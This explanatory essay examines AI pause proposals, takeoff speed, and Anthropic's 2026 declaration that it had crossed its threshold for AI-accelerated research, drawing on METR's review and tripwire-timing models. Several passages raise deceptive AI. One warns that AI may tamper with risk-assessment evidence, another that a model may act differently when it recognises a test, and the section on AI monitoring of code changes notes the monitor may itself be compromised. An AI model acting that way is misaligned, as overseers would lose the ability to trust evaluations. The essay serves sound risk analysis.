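Belrose's first objection is that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose points to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced theories that proved of little use. Amodei partly agrees, and compares studying the models of 2023 to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose's objection is therefore weaker now than in 2023, especially against a plan that continues safety research on existing models.

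Another danger is a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up during a pause. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar can buy doubles every 2.5 years, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause but only about 1.7-fold during a two-year one. In a short pause, new factories and data centres matter more than this improvement. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If better algorithms added another ninefold, the first developer to train a model after a two-year pause could have 90 times as much effective compute as before. Without the pause, developers would probably have reached that level through several models and could have studied each one.

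Governments could avoid much of this jump by limiting the production of chips as well as training. They could also raise the training limit gradually. If they tripled it every three months, an 81-fold increase would take a year. Belrose doubts they would do either, because chips have many other uses and the end of a pause would become a political fight. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) warns that a partial pause could lead to an "unpause" with much faster progress and a more intense race, perhaps because people felt that the pause's supporters had raised a false alarm.

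Belrose also expects a pause in only some countries to help less careful developers. Researchers who cared little about safety could move abroad or work remotely for foreign laboratories, and other governments would see a chance to take the lead. This is a serious problem for a national pause, but less so for one that starts only when several countries have agreed to it and can check on each other. Amodei proposes a milder slowdown, in which companies keep training but take enough time to make each model safe. Rivals would gain less ground than during a complete halt, but researchers would also have less time.

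### Which disagreements depend on takeoff speed

In 2023, Belrose believed that a slow takeoff was the default and that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs. On those assumptions, a pause that creates an overhang could make a fairly safe situation dangerous. If AI is about to automate AI research and cause a fast takeoff anyway, a pause would add much less danger. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that continues, it will weaken Belrose's argument, although a badly planned pause could still make the eventual jump larger.

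A conditional pause works best in a slow takeoff, because developers have time to stop between crossing the tripwire and reaching the danger. Scher and colleagues think that AI which automates its own research could produce a vastly superhuman system within months or a few years, so they want development to stop before that automation begins. Since AI already does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, there may not be much time left to stop.

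Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the takeoff speed. Whether China would accept inspections would depend mainly on what it was offered and what it feared. Belrose would also oppose an effective worldwide pause in a slow takeoff, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to a permanent tyranny.

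## A threshold reached: Anthropic in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In February, the company had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Between those months, its staff and the evaluators at METR tried to work out how fast its models were improving, and sometimes disagreed.

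### What counts as twice the pace

The tripwire in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers AI that automates research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, the company checks only AI research, because it probably suits current models best, is easier to assess, and could quickly bring on the other dangers. Anthropic can reach the tripwire in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which has to meet all of these conditions:

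- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

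Doubling the pace means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, which together gives ninefold growth. Twice that pace is 81-fold growth a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That takes three threefold improvements in a year instead of one, so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast.

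Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. AI then has to multiply the researchers' labour by nine to triple the pace. If it only doubled their labour, research on algorithms would go 1.4 times as fast and models would improve about 14-fold a year instead of ninefold, which is only 1.2 times the old pace of progress. Cotra thinks AI may now have to multiply labour about tenfold to keep progress at twice the old pace, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

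The February wording of the tripwire could have meant a doubling of either researchers' productivity or progress in capabilities. On April 2, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The choice made a large difference, because researchers' productivity may already have doubled by the spring. Kwa (2026) reached that conclusion from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were adding, although others at METR disagree.

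### The February report

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had taken part and the questions offered too few levels of answer. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised how Anthropic had framed the survey, and METR's own earlier studies had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers about AI from the people who use it.

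A small survey can rule out very little, even if everyone agrees. Suppose a company asks ten of its researchers whether AI can do their job, and all ten say no. If the ten are a random sample, as many as a quarter of all its researchers could still think it can, at 95 percent confidence. With a hundred unanimous answers, that limit falls to 3 percent. If the researchers all misjudge the model in the same way, surveying more of them won't help.

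METR also objected that Anthropic had mainly considered full automation. AI could greatly accelerate research long before it replaced every researcher, and that could be dangerous too. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model was automating any important field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about AI research, since a company could automate its own research without telling anyone.

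METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show changes earlier. The August report relied on such leading indicators, but this led to a new disagreement about how to describe them.

### Less than a factor of two

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two, which would put it below the tripwire. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

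Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one by a factor of 2. In the policy's example, where the old pace was a ninefold improvement a year, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold improvement and a factor of 2 means 81-fold. A factor of 1.5 means only 27-fold. Both 1.5 and 1.97 are "less than a factor of two", so people who read only the public report could not tell whether Anthropic was close to its threshold or far from it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

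The cause was also uncertain. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had first sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping it fast. The cause matters for forecasting because a speedup from one unusually good training method may end once the company has made full use of that method, returning progress to its old pace. If AI is sustaining the new pace, each better model could increase it again.

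METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the tripwire. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The two organisations therefore disagreed less than the argument over wording suggests, but someone who read only the public report would not have known that the judgement was a close one.

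The published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times in the system card (safety documentation) for a Haiku model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

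METR's staff carried out a much closer examination from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

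The scores included unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public releases could argue that there had been one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no lasting change in the pace. The internal models made that explanation much harder to believe. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, which is when a model can start helping with research, even if it is never released.

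METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we read that interval as a rough probability range, the chance that the pace had at least doubled was about 40 percent. At those odds, a company should treat the tripwire as crossed if missing a real crossing would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

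But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the result depends heavily on how the statisticians assume task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are much further apart in difficulty than they look, a model that has begun to pass them has improved more than its score reflects. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

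When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow. This is a particular problem for the tripwire because the policy compares the new pace with the fastest earlier one. If Anthropic's best run before AI was much help had been 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

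Most of the team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. They would not have been surprised if the speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement on the benchmarks and on evidence that METR could not publish.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI alone would then not have doubled the pace, but the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. On a stricter reading, Anthropic would need to reach double the pace it would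 now expect without AI, which is 2.4 times its old pace.

One researcher said in an interview that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI the staff now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the change. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In Cotra's simple model, that would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. The agreement doesn't prove much, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and other assumptions would give a different answer.

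AI still could not make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon. METR's findings therefore described a company whose staff had become much faster with AI's help but which was still some way short of full recursive self-improvement.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence before publication, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter most for takeoff speed. If experiments will soon have to wait for computing power, the pace may level off; otherwise it could keep rising. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other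 laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants to slow a race, but McCandlish also helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its own thresholds.

### Three versions of a filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was finishing its work. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to investors, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compared the original filing with the two amended versions that followed.

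In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for accelerated research. METR published its assessment on November 5, and the next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

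On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the decision was not based on what it had observed from its current models, and removed a line saying it had not designated any of them as exceeding the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

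The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic thinks its research is going. The filing also explains why the company might not want to wait for certainty. Much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and by the time a benchmark shows how much better a model is, the company may already be using that model to build the next one.

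Outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it had stopped METR from publishing. A company has a reason to deny reaching a tripwire that would require it to do something expensive. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and some investors may like rapidly accelerating progress, so it is hard to tell in which direction the forecast might be biased.

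Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed the company's safety publications but not its securities filings could easily have missed the decision. Anthropic promised further reports and said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold would mean.

### What the threshold requires

The policy already lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point. The company will attempt ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. Its researchers will test Claude for harmful tendencies by studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic will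 describe the results in risk reports, which at least one independent expert will review.

The logs address a danger that Anthropic described in its filing. As Claude takes over more of the work, the company may lose sight of processes, which could then become hard for any person or group to understand and control. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes a day to the software that trains the next model, and one person can review 50. The company would need 200 reviewers to read them all. If AI sorts the changes first and passes on the most suspicious 1 percent, two reviewers are enough, provided the AI doesn't overlook the changes that matter.

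That is difficult to guarantee when the AI might be the source of the problem. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that at this threshold AI may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and may also be good at deceiving people and tampering with evidence. It wants developers to consider that much of their key evidence may be suspect. AI already takes part in these assessments, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

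The industry recommendations are much stricter than Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, even someone backed by a leading government, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, so even the chief executive should be unable to get around the controls. The developer should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident.

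### Pacing instead of pausing

Before the decision, the company's chief executive had asked for a broader response. Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay calling for a slowdown. First, every leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the developer followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

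Anthropic committed only to the first step and began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. It is waiting on the rest because of the collective action problem it cites in its policy.

By November, Amodei wanted legislation as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. He writes that Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hopes to formalize them over time.

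One kind of speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build later ones. It could use the wait to test the model while its researchers carried on with the old one. As an invented example, suppose the next model would take four months to build with the old model's help. The delay then depends on how much better the new model is:

| Effect of the new model on research | Time to the next model without a wait | With a one-month wait | With a three-month wait |
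|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3.2 months | 3.4 months | 3.8 months |
| 10 times as fast | 0.4 months | 1.3 months | 3.1 months |

If the new model is only slightly better, a three-month wait delays its successor by less than three weeks. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait lengthens the time to its successor from 12 days to about three months. A waiting period therefore causes little delay in a slow takeoff and the most in a fast one, which is what a hedger wants, and nobody needs to know the takeoff speed beforehand.

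A rule like this would need careful drafting. A company could avoid the wait by describing each new model as a minor update to the last one, or by letting its engineers use the model for "ordinary" programming that included training software. The wait would also achieve little unless somebody tested the model during that time and had the power to extend the wait.

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He instead proposes a milder slowdown, in which outside evaluators would confirm that developers had taken enough time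 over safety.

The first two reasons are stronger against a long halt by one company than against a short pause by every leading developer. If all of them stopped for six months, no rival would gain much on the others, and patients would get new cures about six months late. The third reason matters most. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he does not name a test result or an incident that would change his mind.

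He also defends Anthropic's decision to stay among the leaders. He thinks a successful and careful company can push its competitors towards better practices, because they compete for the same employees and customers. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

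### Too little or too much

Many people who accepted METR's findings thought Anthropic's response fell far short. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) wants the world to pull the "emergency brakes" almost immediately. He describes the change within 12 months in how much AI research Anthropic had automated as a paradigm shift. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who defines a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

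Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. According to Cotra, the findings alarmed people so much because, if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that bottlenecks won't slow the process, and the public has not seen METR's evidence about them.

Mowshowitz (2026) is also sceptical of the company's motives. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes the filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. That plan is consistent with Amodei's proposal for speed limits on recursive self-improvement only if the limits apply to everyone, so Anthropic has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want a law that binds its competitors. As a public benefit corporation,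 Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors could therefore justify a delay that cost money, but that duty doesn't oblige them to choose one.

Other critics object to slowing down at all. The four subscribers who sued after the September essay want the faster improvement that competition would have brought them. A supporter of their case could also question the evidence. The estimate for all developers was only 1.4, the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and at least one Anthropic researcher gave most of the credit to hiring. A law that slows medical research because of a disputed index would do real harm and could be hard to repeal.

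These doubts are a stronger argument against a long halt than against pacing in general. An embedded evaluator doesn't delay cures, and a waiting period has little effect if progress is slower than METR thinks. The critics who want an immediate pause have a harder case to prove, because it depends on the acceleration continuing, but they would also lose more by waiting for proof. If Christiano is right about the next 6 to 12 months, another round of reports and filings could take up much of the remaining time.

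### How the parts of the hedge held up

Anthropic's record of unreleased models was its most useful indicator, and its staff surveys were much less useful. In February, the answers were too few and too coarse to show that the risk was low. In October, a twelvefold speed-up in individual staff members' work was compatible with a wide range of rates of progress. METR had also planned a potentially important check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but the company dropped this part halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether safety research was keeping up with the company's other work.

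The threshold was slow to trigger action. If Anthropic crossed it by July 15, which METR considers plausible, the company declared this almost four months late. At twice the old pace, those four months would have brought nearly eight months' worth of progress. METR's investigation alone lasted long enough for about 22 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. Acting on a forecast shortened the delay, but a lower threshold would have shortened it more. A threshold of 1.5 times the old pace, for example, would have required Anthropic to act by September, according to its own estimate for Opus 5.5. The policy suggests that earlier thresholds with milder responses might be sensible, so the company could add one and keep its current threshold.

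Anthropic's promise about what it would do at the threshold was the weakest part. GovAI reads it as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company was already doing. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. The jailbreak-finding goal it met in October concerned safeguards against biological weapons. Those safeguards are useful but do little to control how fast AI improves AI. Starting early was right, because security takes a long time to build, but it also meant that crossing the threshold required few new actions. None of the planned measures obliged the company to stop using its models for research.

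Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. Its firmer promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or if every competitor at the same level is equally careful, and either would be hard to establish while rivals keep their best models private. The embedded evaluators could help if every developer had them, since they could report how close each company was. For now, the decision to pause depends mainly on what Anthropic's leaders believe about safety, and they have not said what evidence would be enough.

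## When the warning comes too late

The main objection to hedging is that in a fast takeoff the signal may arrive too late to use. A hedge works only if there is enough time between the signal and the danger to carry out the response. If a government needs a year to put its protections in place and the danger arrives eight months after the tripwire is crossed, the protections will be four months late, however good its indicators are.

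### Counting the months

Suppose a government measures the speed of AI research as a multiple of its speed before AI was much help. It sets a tripwire at 2 times that speed and believes the danger begins at 16 times. It takes 3 months to detect that research has passed the tripwire, 1 month to decide what to do and 12 months to do it, for a total of 16 months. These numbers are invented, but 4 months for detecting and deciding is plausible, since Anthropic may have taken almost that long to declare its own acceleration in 2026.

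Research speed has to double three times to go from 2 to 16. If it doubles every 6 months, the government has 18 months and finishes with two months to spare. If it doubles every month, the government has 3 months, and the danger arrives just as officials learn that research has passed the tripwire.

In general, the warning lasts

*d* × log₂(*D*/*T*)

where *d* is the doubling time, *D* is the speed at which the danger begins, and *T* is the tripwire. If the response has a lead time of *L*, the tripwire can be no higher than *D*/2^(*L*/*d*). In the example, this gives:

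| Research speed doubles every | Warning from a tripwire at 2 times | Highest tripwire that leaves 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 months | 6.3 times normal speed |
| 6 months | 18 months | 2.5 times |
| 4 months | 12 months | 1 times |
| 1 month | 3 months | 0.0002 times |

With a doubling time of 4 months, the tripwire would have to be set at normal research speed, so the alarm would go off before research had sped up at all. The government would have to build the protection before there was any signal. Its original plan fails whenever the doubling time is shorter than about 5.3 months.

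The plan can also fail if the danger begins at a different speed than expected. If it begins at 12 times normal speed, a doubling time of 6 months gives only 15.5 months of warning, and the government is two weeks late.

A pause can make up for some of the missing time, because the government can build the protection while research is stopped. But the government still has to detect the acceleration and decide to pause. If research speed doubles every month, those two steps take 4 months and the danger arrives after 3, so even a government that could stop all AI research on the day it decided would be a month late.

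### Why the warning might be short

The example assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. If AI does the research, each doubling could be faster than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much labour a company would gain from AI that matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher up to a full day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

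Much of the acceleration could also happen out of sight. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise" in the workshop report that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in January 2026. The more a model helps with research, the more reason a company has to keep it private, so the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can see may grow during a takeoff. In the example with six-month doublings, a government that learns of the acceleration three months after the company has already lost its two spare months.

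Measurements may lag most for the research skills where warning matters most. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks as a ladder, from software engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting the direction of research. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on those rungs until shortly before full automation, and suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can also appear safer than it is on any of these measurements.

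### No fire alarm

Even an early signal is useless if people argue about it until the danger arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) predicted that people would do this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire as smoke filled the room. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time.

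Yudkowsky thinks that when people in a group see smoke, they try to look calm while checking how everyone else is reacting, so they all see calm people. A fire alarm solves this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. When it rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that would work like a fire alarm.

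One reason is that people can always explain an impressive result either as a large improvement in AI or as a sign that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence. He took AlphaGo's later success at Go more seriously, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

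Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either, and people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts miss a breakthrough.

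If-then commitments are an attempt to build the missing alarm. One reader of the essay pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they practiced it in school. A government could similarly announce its tripwire in advance and rehearse the response. Embarrassment is a smaller obstacle than in 2017, now that the heads of four leading AI companies have publicly supported a slowdown. But people still disagree about what the evidence means, as the reactions to METR's findings about Anthropic showed.

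Sometimes people disagree about whether progress is accelerating because they use different scales. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly steady when measured in Elo ratings. Every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. A commitment to act "if progress accelerates" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

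### Four futures that start the same way

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could develop:

- In an explosion, AI makes research 20 percent more productive at first, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times.
- In a fizzle, AI takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement is harder to find and progress levels off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of the work that AI cannot do limit the speed of the whole.
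- In an expanding pie, research may go very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four can begin with AI doing a growing share of the work and research going somewhat faster. Suppose AI can never automate 10 percent of research. By Amdahl's law, research can go at most 10 times as fast. It passes the government's tripwire of 2 times but never reaches the danger level of 16 times, so the alarm is false. The government can rule out this kind of false alarm only once research goes more than 10 times as fast. If speed doubles every 6 months, that leaves about four months before research reaches the danger level.

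The workshop's participants had similar trouble agreeing on what would change their minds. Someone who expected slow progress might cite AI's struggles with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion could reply that better software tools would soon fix this and that AI would then catch up quickly. This is why Toner and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. But most participants who disagreed about the odds still agreed that one was possible and that people should prepare for it.

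### Why the warning might be long enough

The best-known argument for expecting a warning is in Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much, he concludes that people would see AI transforming the economy before anyone built the most dangerous systems.

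Christiano thinks this argument has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considers human evolution the best argument on the other side. Humans have taken over the planet, while chimpanzees, their close relatives, have almost no technology. If AI followed the same pattern, a slightly worse AI would be of little use and give little warning. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for ability at science, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can. He answers the argument from recursive self-improvement similarly, saying that a weaker AI would already be improving itself, only more slowly.

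So far, events have mostly supported Christiano. AI sped up research at Anthropic well before it could do the research alone, and METR was able to measure this. But a continuous takeoff can be short. If research speed doubles smoothly every month, a tripwire set at a 2x speedup gives only three months' warning. Christiano now expects very rapid progress.

Computing power may be a better reason to expect a longer warning. A company could gain millions of AI researchers and still have only enough chips to test a small fraction of their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose both matter equally at first, and labour then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same:

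| σ | How much faster research goes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times, and never more, however much labour there is |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), software alone can drive an explosion only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is above 1 in their basic model but below 1 in a model that focuses on frontier experiments. Chan and colleagues say the second result applies if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI might help improve these predictions.

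Training time could be another bottleneck. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't do much to speed up a run already under way. They might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by finding more efficient ways to train.

Automated AI research might also take time to affect the rest of the world. Toner and colleagues point out that many fields require trial and error, so an AI that was excellent at AI research might still need a lot of new data and real experiments to make progress in biology or manufacturing. That delay would give governments more time to respond, but it would help less against mainly digital dangers, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems.

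### How fast the models say it could go

Chan and colleagues model what happens once AI does all the research. They start with

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* is how much extra labour helps, and *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once research is fully automated, better software provides proportionally more labour, so *E* rises in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A*, or the pace of progress, is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, progress speeds up by itself.

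The key parameter is *r*, the ratio *λ*/*β*. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three areas are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

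The equation also implies that each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before. With these figures, the pace first doubles after about nine and a half months. The next three doublings, which bring it to 16 times its starting level, take about 8 months in total. A government might reasonably expect each of them to take as long as the first, and so think it had 28 months.

Changing *r* makes a large difference. The following figures use the same equation, with *β* set to 1 and a first doubling of software quality that takes 4.5 months:

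| *r* | Time until progress is 10 times as fast | Time from 2 times to 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years | 29 months |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 15 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 8 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 4 months |

The government's 16-month response would be in time only in the first row's scenario. If *r* is below 1, progress slows and there is no explosion. The evidence does not rule out any of these values. The 90 percent credible intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, and the highest upper bound is 3.2.

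The estimates could also be biased. Companies were adding computing power quickly during the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. The model also ignores bottlenecks in computing power and data, so its dates are closer to a fast case than to a forecast.

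An explosion also has to stop when software reaches the limit of how much it can improve. With the average figures, software has to become about 1,200 times better before progress is 16 times as fast. If it could become only 100 times better, progress would never be more than about 6 times as fast, and the danger in the example would not arise. Tom Davidson tried to estimate this limit for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by asking people how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. He calls the results especially speculative, and has agreed with critics that he should have used a much wider range and given more weight to very large explosions.

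Ord objects to treating progress as continuous, because AI improves in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel back. AI research has similar loops, some of which last months. Ord calls the length of a loop its generation time, and proves that capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He considers that very unlikely. He thinks progress could instead speed up until the loops can't get any shorter, then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

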